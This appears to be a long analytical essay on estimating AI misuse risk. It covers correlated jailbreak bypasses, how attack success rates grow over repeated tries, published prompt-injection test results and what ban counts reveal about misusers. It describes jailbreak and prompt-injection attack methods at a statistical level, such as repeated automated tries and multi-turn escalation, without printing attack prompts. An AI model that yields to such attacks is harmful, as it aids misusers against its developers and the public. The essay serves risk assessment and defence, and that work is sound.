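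| Each user with probability 1 in 10 million | 100% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In the last row, there is a 90.5% chance that none of the million users can succeed, in which case no attempt succeeds in any month. Any user who can succeed does so ten times. These repeated successes raise the expected number of successes, but not the chance of at least one.

The result depends on the same people staying and the company not noticing the misuse. If a million new users replaced the old ones every month, each month's chance would be independent of the last, and the chance of at least one success over ten months would return to 63%. If the company banned users after their first success, the chance in the last row would stay at 9.5%, but the expected number of successes would fall from 1 to 0.1.

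### Whether variation always shortens survival

Sotos's model gives every entity the same yearly chance P of ending civilization. Sotos argues that this is the best case, because for a given average P, any variation between entities would lower both the chance of surviving a given number of years and the median survival time. Sotos gives the example of one entity that is certain to act, which would end civilization immediately however harmless the others were.

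The claim is correct if the average of the actors' actual chances is fixed. With a million actors and an average chance of one in a million per year, civilization has a 37% chance of surviving the first year if all the actors are equally dangerous. If one is certain to act that year and the others never will, the average is the same but the chance of survival is zero.

This effect can be very small, though. With 180,000 actors and an average P of one in ten million, the individual chances add up to 0.018 a year. Including one person certain to act would raise that sum more than fiftyfold and change the average. The most unequal arrangement with the same average gives one person a 1.8% chance each year and everybody else none, which shortens the median survival time of 39 years by about four months.

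The claim fails if each actor's chance of acting is drawn at random once and then stays fixed. Suppose each of a million actors has a one-in-a-million chance of being certain to act, and otherwise never acts. The average P is still one in a million, but the chance of survival soon differs from what it would be if every actor had a one-in-a-million chance of acting each time.

| Years | Survival if every actor has P = 1 in a million | Survival if each actor has a 1-in-a-million chance of being certain to act |
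|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 37% |

There is a 37% chance that none of the actors is certain to act, in which case civilization survives indefinitely. If all the actors instead have the same chance of acting, somebody eventually does.

Half of all civilizations end within the first year in both columns, so these numbers don't show whether the claim about the median is right. With 100,000 actors instead of a million, equal chances give a median of about seven years. With random draws, there is a 90% chance that nobody is certain to act, so the risk never reaches 50% and there is no median. Sotos's claim is therefore wrong here too.

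Sotos bases the claim on the positive exponent in the survival formula, C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey). But when the exponent is above 1, the formula is convex in P, so by Jensen's inequality a random P gives a higher average chance of survival than a P fixed at its mean.

The same applies if everybody shares one value of P and we don't know what it is. Suppose P for the 180,000 actors is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in ten million, which averages one in ten million. The median survival time rises from 39 years to about 65, because there is now a 50% chance that P is the lower value. But the risk still reaches 5% in just under three years.

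### One event that changes everyone's chance

An unknown P is the same for every user and never changes, whereas a public bypass affects every user but may not appear in a given year. In the example of a million users who each try once a year, we can assume that the safeguards are perfect unless a public bypass appears. We can also assume that the chance of one appearing in a given year is 1%, and that it would raise each user's chance of success to one in 10,000.

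The expected number of successes is still 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1. But in 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the remaining year there are about 100, almost always between 70 and 130. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 1%, compared with 63% when users are independent.

With q now standing for the chance that all N users share, the inequality has the same form as the one for repeated months:

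1 − average of (1 − q)^N ≤ 1 − (1 − average of q)^N

The gap can be much larger because the exponent is a million users instead of ten months.

Real safeguards also fail without a public bypass. In the next table, some of the expected successes happen independently, and the rest come from a bypass that has a 1% chance of appearing. The expected number of successes is always 1.

| Share of expected successes due to the bypass | Chance of at least one success | Chance of ten or more | Average number if the bypass appears |
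|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1 in 9 million | – |
| 50% | 40% | 1% | about 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | about 90 |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Even a bypass responsible for half the expected successes makes a year with ten or more about 90,000 times as likely. The variance of the count separates the two sources of spread:

variance = N × average of q(1 − q) + N² × variance of q

The first part of the variance comes from individual users' luck and is about 1 in both extreme rows. The second part comes from the shared cause and is 0 when users are independent and 99 when every success depends on the bypass. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) therefore rises from 1 to 10.

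The second part grows with the square of the number of users, so it doesn't average out as a service gets larger. With 100 million users and the same chances, the expected number of successes is 100 a year. If users were independent, almost every year would have between 70 and 130. Users who depended on the bypass would have no successes in 99 years out of 100 and about 10,000 in the remaining year. The law of large numbers makes the total predictable only when most of the risk is independent.

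A record without a successful misuse is also much less reassuring when users' successes share a cause. If a million users were independent and the expected number of successes were 1 a year, ten years without a success would happen only about once in 22,000 times. If the same expected number came entirely from a bypass with a 1% chance of occurring each year, ten years without a success would have a 90% chance.

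### Shared causes in AI

A company that hosts an AI system usually gives large numbers of people the same model and the same filters, so a mistake in an update can weaken the safeguards for all of them on the same day, even if no attacker has found anything new. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms had the same effect on a smaller scale. Sharing filters also means that one change can lower many misusers' chances at once. Anthropic says it can adjust how clearly safe a request must look before its filters let it through, and that it made the filters stricter for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Stricter filters also block more innocent requests.

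Reusable bypasses are the most obvious shared cause. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who find and share them may have no harmful plans. A hobbyist who posts a universal jailbreak for fun can still raise the chances of success for every determined user who reads the post. The number of people looking for bypasses therefore also matters, even if nearly all of them mean no harm.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks covers much of what determines a cluster's size. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. For ease of obtaining, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. In November 2026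 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026).

These scales grade jailbreaks that somebody has already found, so they can help estimate how much damage a bypass would do, but not the 1% chance in the example that one appears. That chance depends partly on what the finders do next, because a bypass that reaches the company first may never become a shared cause. Anthropic accepts reports of possible jailbreaks from security researchers. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays for reports and also buys jailbreaks on black markets if a misuser could afford them.

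When users copy tactics that worked, each success raises other users' overall chances instead of only linking them, so the expected number of successes rises. Suppose each success leads to an average of half a further success through copying, and those successes are copied at the same rate. Each original success then produces an average of two in total, including itself, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If the expected number of original successes is 1, copying raises the expected total to 2. The chance of at least one success stays at 63%, because copying requires an earlier success.

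A leak of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would last longer than most bypasses because the company would have no control over the copies. If a leak has a 1% chance each year and would cause 100 successes in every year from then on, the expected number of successes in the first year is 1. By the tenth year, there is nearly a 10% chance that the model has leaked, and the expected number for that year is about 9.6. That number would be lower if better models had replaced the leaked one or defences had improved.

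### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in nuclear plants, which have backup pumps and generators so that a single breakdown does no harm. If each of three pumps fails one time in 1,000, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a billion. But if one in twenty of each pump's failures comes from something that disables all three, such as a design fault or a repeated maintenance mistake, all three fail together about one time in 20,000. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the share of failures it accounts for, here 5%, is the beta factor. The share due to the bypass in the earlier table corresponds to the beta factor.

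The NRC, which regulates nuclear safety in the United States, groups components that might fail together, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Grouping AI users in a similar way would be useful. People who use the same model version through the same filters belong together, while a bypass that works for them may not affect people who use another company's system. The NRC also warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that every public bypass works on all its models and for every harmful request.

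In the pump example, a common cause makes disaster more likely because a plant is in danger only if all its pumps fail. Misuse is different because a single success may be enough for disaster, and for the same expected number of successes, a common cause makes it less likely that there will be at least one.

The layers of safeguards within one AI system are much more like the pumps, since a harmful request has to get past all of them. Suppose refusal training misses 1% of harmful requests and a filter also misses 1%. If the two fail independently, one request in 10,000 gets through. If the filter instead misses 10% of the requests that get past refusal training, perhaps because the same wording gets past both, one in 1,000 gets through. Correlation between safeguards, unlike correlation between users, therefore changes the expected number of successes, in this case by a factor of ten. An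 estimate of that number can be badly wrong if it assumes that safeguards fail independently.

### Average harm and the worst year

When harms simply add up, as losses from fraud do, the expected total depends on the number of tries, the average chance of success and the damage from each success. Wrongly assuming that users are independent doesn't change this total, provided that the average chance includes the rare years with a public bypass. If 1 success a year is expected overall and 90% of the expected successes come from those rare years, someone who measured the chance only in ordinary years would estimate 0.1 successes a year.

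The chance that a bypass appears is just as important. If it is 10% instead of 1%, the expected number of successes from the bypass is ten times higher. Universal jailbreaks were already public by early 2026, so 1% could easily be too low for a real system.

If the first success ends everything, as in Sotos's model, treating users as independent when they share a cause overstates the danger. In the example, it gives a risk of 63% a year instead of 1%. Over long periods, treating users as independent rather than giving them all the same uncertain P makes a similar difference.

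Assuming independence is much more dangerous when preparing for a bad year. To be ready for all but one year in a thousand, hospitals and police would need to cope with five attacks if users were independent, but about 113 if every success depended on the bypass. Damage may also grow faster than the number of attacks, because emergency services can respond to only so many at once. If damage grew with the square of the number of attacks, expected annual damage would be about 50 times greater with the bypass than with independent users, even though the expected number of attacks would be the same.

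Clustering makes a quick response more valuable. If a company could find and fix the bypass after ten successes, it would prevent about 90 more in the year the bypass appeared and cut the expected number of successes from 1 a year to 0.1. With independent users, a fix after ten successes would prevent almost nothing, because there would hardly ever be ten in a year.

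## How success rates grow when an attacker tries again

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 63%. Developers can check whether real systems behave this way with safety tests that let an attacker pursue the same goal many times. Some of these tests exist already, and they measure the success rate within k tries, which is the share of test goals that the attacker achieves at least once in k tries. In most published results, this rate rises more slowly than the same calculation predicts, sometimes far more slowly.

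### Published rates

Most of the figures come from tests of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file for someone else's AI agent to read and obey. The security firm Gray Swan built one test from a competition among thousands of expert testers, keeping the attacks that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%.

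Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes results from a newer Gray Swan test with 28 scenarios. A single try against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At least one of 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time, about half the rate expected if the tries were independent. The table also includes results from an expanded version of that test and from tests that allowed the attacker 200 tries. The 200-try figures come from Anthropic for Opus 4.5 and from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6.

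| Model and test | Success on one try | Tries (k) | Success within k tries | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5, expanded Gray Swan test | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 9% |
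| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |

Success rates from different tests are not comparable. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, mainly because Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates in the September results. Anthropic reports 0.1% after one try, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The first figure comes from five successes in about 7,100 runs, so it is closer to 0.07%. Independent tries at that rate would give 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15, as observed. This match is weak evidence that the goals were equally hard, because when successes are this rare, the chances nearly add up however unevenly they are spread. Even if all five successes had come from one of the 37 scenarios, the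 rate within 15 tries would have been about 0.9%.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test included. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human testers who tried to break it. Comparisons with older models are useful, but they don't show how quickly an attacker's success rate climbs with more tries. When VentureBeat compared what three developers had published about earlier models, only Anthropic had given rates by number of tries.

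### From hijacked agents to misuse

In prompt-injection tests the attacker is an outsider and the user is a victim, so the rates are a poor guide to how often users succeed in misusing a system. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the agent reads. The attacks themselves also differed, so the type of attacker may not explain the whole gap.

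A model can also get better at resisting hijacking by outsiders without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its users. Opus 5.5 resisted hijacking at least as well as Opus 5, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Users can read each refusal and change their request, which a remote hijacker often can't do, but Anthropic can ban users between tries.

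The slow growth is more likely to carry over than the rates themselves, because its main cause applies equally to harmful requests from users.

### Easy goals and hard goals

Goals differ greatly in difficulty, but the prediction from independence uses the average chance of success for all of them. Suppose a test has 100 goals, and 22 have a 14% chance of success per try while the other 78 are impossible. The average chance is 3.1%, the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker achieves about three goals on the first try and about 20 within 15 tries at each, which matches the published rate. Nearly all the remaining goals are impossible, so even 100 tries at each would raise the total only to 22.

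The tries at any one goal can be fully independent in this example. A prediction from the average success rate is still too high for more than one try because of Jensen's inequality, as it is when users' chances differ.

Anthropic's July results for Opus 5 show how much an attacker's chance of success can vary between scenarios. In the computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded 15 times (0.54%), always in the same scenario. If the chance had been equal across scenarios, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. In the coding test, 0.56% of tries succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with about 27 if the chances had been equal.

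### The beta model

Real goals fall along a range from easy to impossible. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the chances of success across these goals follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. The average chance is α/(α + β), and when α is well below 1, many goals have a chance very close to zero.

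A goal with chance θ survives N independent tries with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives a product with one factor for each try:

failure rate after N tries = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next try fails, given that all earlier tries failed. After j failures, the next try therefore succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). This probability falls as failures accumulate because a goal that an attacker has repeatedly failed to achieve is probably a hard one, not because the system has changed.

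For large N, the product is very close to a simple power law:

failure rate after N tries ≈ C × N^(−α)

C is a constant equal to Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions.

Take α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which gives an average chance of 0.1/10, or 1%.

| Tries at each goal | Success rate if every goal has a 1% chance | Success rate with Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Chance on the next try if all have failed (beta model) |
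|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 50% | 0.001% |

Ten times as many tries multiplies the failure rate by about 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, so each tenfold increase achieves only about a fifth of the goals that remain. Reaching 95% of the goals would take 299 tries each if the chances were equal. In the beta model it would take roughly 100 trillion. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

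The 22% applies to somebody who wants one particular answer. Somebody who would accept any of several answers has a better chance. If the difficulties of getting different answers are unrelated, ten tries at each of ten answers give a 51% chance of at least one success, and one try at each of 100 answers gives 63%. Without a universal jailbreak, a misuser who needs several answers is much worse off, because one hard answer can block the project. With 100 tries for each of five answers, the chance of getting all five is about 0.05%, compared with 10% if every answer had a 1% chance per try.

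### When the slow growth ends

The power law requires some goals to be almost perfectly safe. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general result that doesn't require a beta distribution:

failure rate after k tries ≈ constant × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here e^(−μ) is the highest chance, across all of the attacker's goals, that a single try fails, and ν depends on how many goals come close to that maximum. If tries at some goals almost always fail, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest goal has an appreciable chance of success on each try, μ is above zero and the attacker's failure rate eventually falls exponentially. In the experiments, the more capable model stayed close to the power law under attack, while a small Llama model departed from it.

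A short test may not distinguish the two cases. Suppose the attacker in the beta example also had an extra, independent 0.1% chance of achieving each goal on every try. The success rate within 100 tries would be 29% instead of 22%, and a tester could easily attribute the difference to a slightly different set of goals. Within 10,000 tries, the attacker would achieve practically every goal instead of half of them.

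### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their model on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of test questions, so their data concern the kind of request a misuser would make. They ran three automated attacks against two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used two automated judges to decide which answers were harmful. This gave 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. For each combination they made 100 tries per request, estimated α from the number of successes, and predicted the success rate within 1,000 tries:

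predicted rate within N tries = 1 − (1 − rate within n tries) × (n/N)^α

With n = 100 and N = 1,000, the predictions missed the measured rates by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. The baseline treats the share of successes in a request's first 100 tries as that request's true chance of success on each try, then applies the formula for independent tries.

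The baseline gives a request with no successes in 100 tries a chance of exactly zero. But a request with a true chance of 0.5% has a 61% probability of producing no success in 100 tries, and it is almost certain to produce one within 1,000. The baseline's predictions were therefore usually too low. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted a success rate of 77.2% and the beta model predicted 89.4%, while the measured rate was 92.6%. A developer who instead used one average chance for all requests would overestimate the risk from the same 100 tries.

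The beta model needs fairly little data. Its average error in predicting success rates at 1,000 tries was 2.3 percentage points when it was fitted to 50 tries per request and 1.3 points when it was fitted to 200. Feng and colleagues also used it to predict how many tries an attack would need to succeed on 95% of the requests. In one case the prediction was 466 tries and the measured number was 484.

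These predictions are good, but they were made for models that are easy to break. Between 72% and 100% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 tries, so there were plenty of successes to estimate α from. With only five successes in 7,100 runs, as for Fable 5.1, α would be almost unknown. Extending the curve from 100 tries to 1,000 is also a much smaller step than extending it to a million.

The beta distribution doesn't fit every test either. When fitted to the attack success rates for Opus 4.5 after one try and within ten tries, it predicts a rate of about 85% within 100 tries. Gray Swan found 63%. That test probably had more near-impossible goals than the distribution allows for.

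Mistakes by the judge matter more as tries accumulate. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack will appear to achieve 63% of impossible goals within 1,000 tries. For one attack on the Llama model, the success rate within 1,000 tries was 97.6% according to one of Feng and colleagues' judges and 88.0% according to the other. A tester can reduce this error by having people check the successes, which is practical when there are few.

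### Why rankings reverse

A system that looks safer after one try can be less safe after many. Suppose that on each try, system A has a 50% chance of failing on each of a tenth of the attackers' goals and never fails on the others, while system B has a 1% chance of failing on any given goal. After one try, A fails on 5% of the goals and B on 1%. B's rate passes A's at the eleventh try, and within 100 tries B fails on 63% of the goals and A on 10%. B is therefore five times safer against casual users who give up after one refusal, but A is much safer against determined users. A's developer also has fewer weaknesses to fix.

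The ranking of attacks can also change with repeated tries. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 tries, it succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the other. A tester who chose the attack with the higher single-try success rate would have underestimated what a persistent attacker could do.

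Extra safeguards can also lower the success rate per try without lowering the rate over many tries. When Anthropic added them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a computer-use test, the success rate on one try fell from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 tries rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is equivalent to one more scenario out of 14, so it may be luck. In the July coding test, filters that check what an agent reads reduced the share of successful tries against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11 out of 40. Neither result is strong evidence that the safeguards backfired, but both are reasons to doubt that a lower rate per try will protect a system against 200 tries.

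### Attackers who learn and defences that change

The beta model assumes that the chance of achieving a goal stays the same across tries. A person who learns from refusals can raise that chance. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles after every ten failures, the probability of at least one success within 70 tries is 73%, compared with 7% without learning.

How much people learn in practice is less clear. The automated attacker in the 200-try test of Opus 4.5 could refine its attacks, but its success rate still rose much more slowly than it would have if the tries were independent. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested attacks by users and found that attacks that adapted to refusals usually succeeded within the first one or two refinements, after which more refinement added little. Attackers may soon run out of useful things to learn, or they may achieve the easy goals first, so that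 later refinements still help but are used on much harder goals.

Longer conversations may raise an attacker's success rate more than repeating a request does. VentureBeat describes an outside test of GPT-5.2 in which the success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations with several turns. An attacker with an independent 4.3% chance per try would need about 35 tries to have a 78.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

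A better attacker can also raise the success rate at every number of tries. For the September tests, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. In coding tasks without the extra filters, the share of successful tries rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Opus 5 went from the harder model to attack to the easier one, with no change in the number of tries. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on the test scenarios, an advantage that Anthropic points out real attackers rarely have. Even so, success rates measured with one attacker don't reliably predict what a more skilled one will achieve.

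The defence may also change between tries. In the September coding test with the weaker attacker, Anthropic's safety filters sent most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The success rate measured for Fable 5.1 was therefore almost entirely that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have to measure the curve again if it replaced Opus 4.8 or changed when the filters use it, even if Fable 5.1 stayed the same.

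## What is known about who misuses AI systems

A system's failure rate within 200 tries matters only if some people make 200 tries. If nearly all misusers give up after one refusal, the failure rate on the first try is a better guide to the risk. AI companies could check their own records to see how many times misusers try, but they mostly publish case studies and totals of banned accounts. These show that some misusers are very persistent, but not how much of the misuse comes from them.

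### Anthropic's case studies

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly using Claude's answers to train a rival model. Those responsible ranged from criminals out for money and companies that sell spyware to state propaganda bodies, hacking groups that probably worked for governments, and individuals with political motives.

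Some of these operations were large. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, though safeguards blocked many of its requests. A China-based company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people and generated about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. But Anthropic also found individuals running hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, so the scale of an operation no longer indicates how many people are behind it.

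The five biological cases are harder to classify. Three involved research on dangerous viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. The users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and they had disguised their locations. One exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked such work. Research of this kind can lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Since misuse requires intent, it's possible that none of these cases counts.

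Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are poor evidence of how common each kind of misuser is, though good evidence of what some misusers do. The company came closer to a representative count once, when it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

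### How detection distorts the picture

Even if Anthropic had published every case it found, persistent users would be overrepresented. Suppose 1,000 people each make one harmful request, ten people each make 100, and the company has a 1% chance of catching any given request. It would catch about ten of the people who made one request and about six of the ten who made 100. Persistent users would be 1% of the misusers but nearly 40% of those caught. If the company then published only the most striking cases, all of them might involve persistent users.

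Skill, unlike persistence, makes misusers less likely to be caught. Anthropic points out that sophisticated actors make their requests look like legitimate research, so people who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. The people a company catches are therefore probably more persistent than the average misuser and worse at hiding. The most worrying group, people who are both persistent and good at hiding, could be over- or underrepresented among those caught.

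### A rate from ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal's finding that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons is more useful for estimating a rate because it is a count, though a vague one. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. If "hundreds" means 300, that is one user in 2.3 million. A range of 200 to 900 people gives a rate between one in 3.5 million and one in 780,000.

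The period the requests cover is also uncertain. Pearl writes that they came "last summer", while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports them "since last summer", which could mean a year. If 300 people made these requests in three months, the same pace would give 1,200 people a year, or 1.7 per million users. If the 300 were spread over a year, during which ChatGPT grew to about a billion users, the rate would be only 0.3 per million.

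These rates are a lower bound on the share of users who asked, because OpenAI can't have detected everyone. They are also an upper bound on the share whom OpenAI detected and who meant harm, because some of those detected surely meant none. Neither bound applies to the number that matters most, which is how many users meant harm, detected or not:

users who meant harm = D × s / c

Suppose a company detects 300 people. If 1% of them meant harm, and the company detects 80% of the users who mean harm, then about four users meant harm in total. If 20% of them meant harm and the company detects 5% of such users, the total is 1,200. Nobody has published an estimate of either percentage, so the number of people detected is, alone, compatible with almost any view of the risk. The rate doesn't support Bostrom's guess that one person in a million would destroy civilization if they could, although the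 two figures are close. Asking about a poison is very different from being willing to destroy civilization, and most of those who meant harm would probably have failed later anyway.

Another possible measure is how many users OpenAI considers dangerous enough to report. OpenAI told no authorities about the hundreds of users, though it says it does so when a danger is credible. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises another Wall Street Journal report, which says the company typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. With a billion users, that is at most one case per 33 million users a year. But some employees wanted to refer more cases, while the legal team argued for users' privacy, so the number depends on the company's threshold for reporting as well as on how many dangerous users it has.

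### What a count of banned accounts measures

Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, next update, 2025). The total then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, July 2026).

Bans rose eightfold in six months, but misuse may not have risen as much. The company bans accounts for harmful requests, but also for breaking its commercial terms or connecting from an unsupported country, and it doesn't say how many bans had each cause. Its description of the bans in August 2025 mentioned only violations of its usage policy, so the later totals may cover more kinds of violation. Better detection would also raise the number of bans even if misuse stayed the same.

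Counting accounts is also a poor way to count the people who misuse AI. The Chinese company Alibaba reached Claude through two large groups of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first group, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to the other. In one of the biological cases, by contrast, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller used a single account. In another case, criminals stole the key to a company's AI account and used it for about three weeks. The Russian team behind a drone project used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

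Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals, up from about 3% a year earlier. The true error rate is unknown because most people with banned accounts don't appeal, partly because many of the accounts are fake.

Counts for a single kind of harm are more useful. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, fewer than one in 1,700 of all the accounts it banned in that period. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, Anthropic included only the accounts banned for cyber misuse that it knew enough about to assess thoroughly. This selection probably favours heavy users again.

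In the same analysis, Anthropic recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. It identified them by summarizing what each account had done and matching the summary to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. A technique could count as one action whether it took one request or a thousand, so the average doesn't measure how many attempts each account made.

A company's records also miss what its users do elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to use several companies' models, and described a probably Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier ban. Someone who makes ten attempts at each of five companies would appear in their records as five people who each stopped after ten.

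### Repeat offenders in Philadelphia

Criminologists have much better data on how offences are distributed among offenders than exists for AI misuse. Wolfgang, Figlio and Sellin (1972) followed nearly 10,000 boys born in Philadelphia in 1945. The police arrested about 6% of them at least five times before they turned 18, and these "chronic offenders" accounted for just over half of the recorded offences.

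Later studies found similar results. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1990), in *Chronic Juvenile Offender*, compared the original group with 13,160 boys born in Philadelphia in 1958. In the younger group, 7.5% were chronic offenders and accounted for 61% of the offences. In Racine, Wisconsin, 7% of the children born in 1942 accounted for 51% of police contacts up to age 32. According to an encyclopedia article, *Criminal Careers*, chronic offenders make up 5% to 10% of the population and commit over half of offences. The costs of crime may be even more concentrated. A study of the younger Philadelphia group attributed nearly half of the total cost to 3.1% of its sample.

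Luck would concentrate arrests among some boys even if all were equally likely to offend. If boys averaged one arrest each and had the same chance of being arrested, about 8% would have three or more arrests, and they would account for 26% of all arrests. But only one boy in 270 would have five or more, whereas one in 17 did in Philadelphia. Either the boys differed greatly from the start or early arrests made later ones more likely.

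The 6% figure is a share of all the boys, about 65% of whom had never been arrested. Chronic offenders were 18% of the boys who had been arrested, and they averaged about five times as many offences as the other offenders. The comparison among offenders is the relevant one for AI. Almost no chatbot users try to misuse it, so misuse must be extremely concentrated among users as a whole, and the disagreement is about how concentrated it is among misusers.

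If 1,000 misusers followed the Philadelphia pattern, the most active 180 would make about 52% of the attempts. Stopping all 180 before they started would leave the other 48%, so attempts would be less concentrated than we would expect if a few determined users carried most of the risk. Successes would be more concentrated if the most active people were also more skilled. If each of their attempts were three times as likely to succeed as other people's, they would have about 76% of the successes.

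The comparison works best for fraud and hacking, which people commit repeatedly. It is much weaker for mass killing, because an attacker rarely gets a second chance. Arrest records also have a detection problem, since police may more closely watch people they have already arrested.

Misuse of AI could easily be more concentrated than ordinary crime, mainly because automation lets one actor make far more attempts than a person could by hand. In one of Anthropic's distillation cases, a company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would get past a protection. Claude rejected the vast majority, but a few worked, and the company used those in a larger operation. If 1,000 other people had each made ten attempts, this one company would still have made more than half of all attempts.

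### The number of attackers changes

Even an accurate count of misusers can soon be out of date. Events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that the number of misuse projects people start can change within weeks, at least for hacking. The uplift model, however, uses a fixed number for each year.

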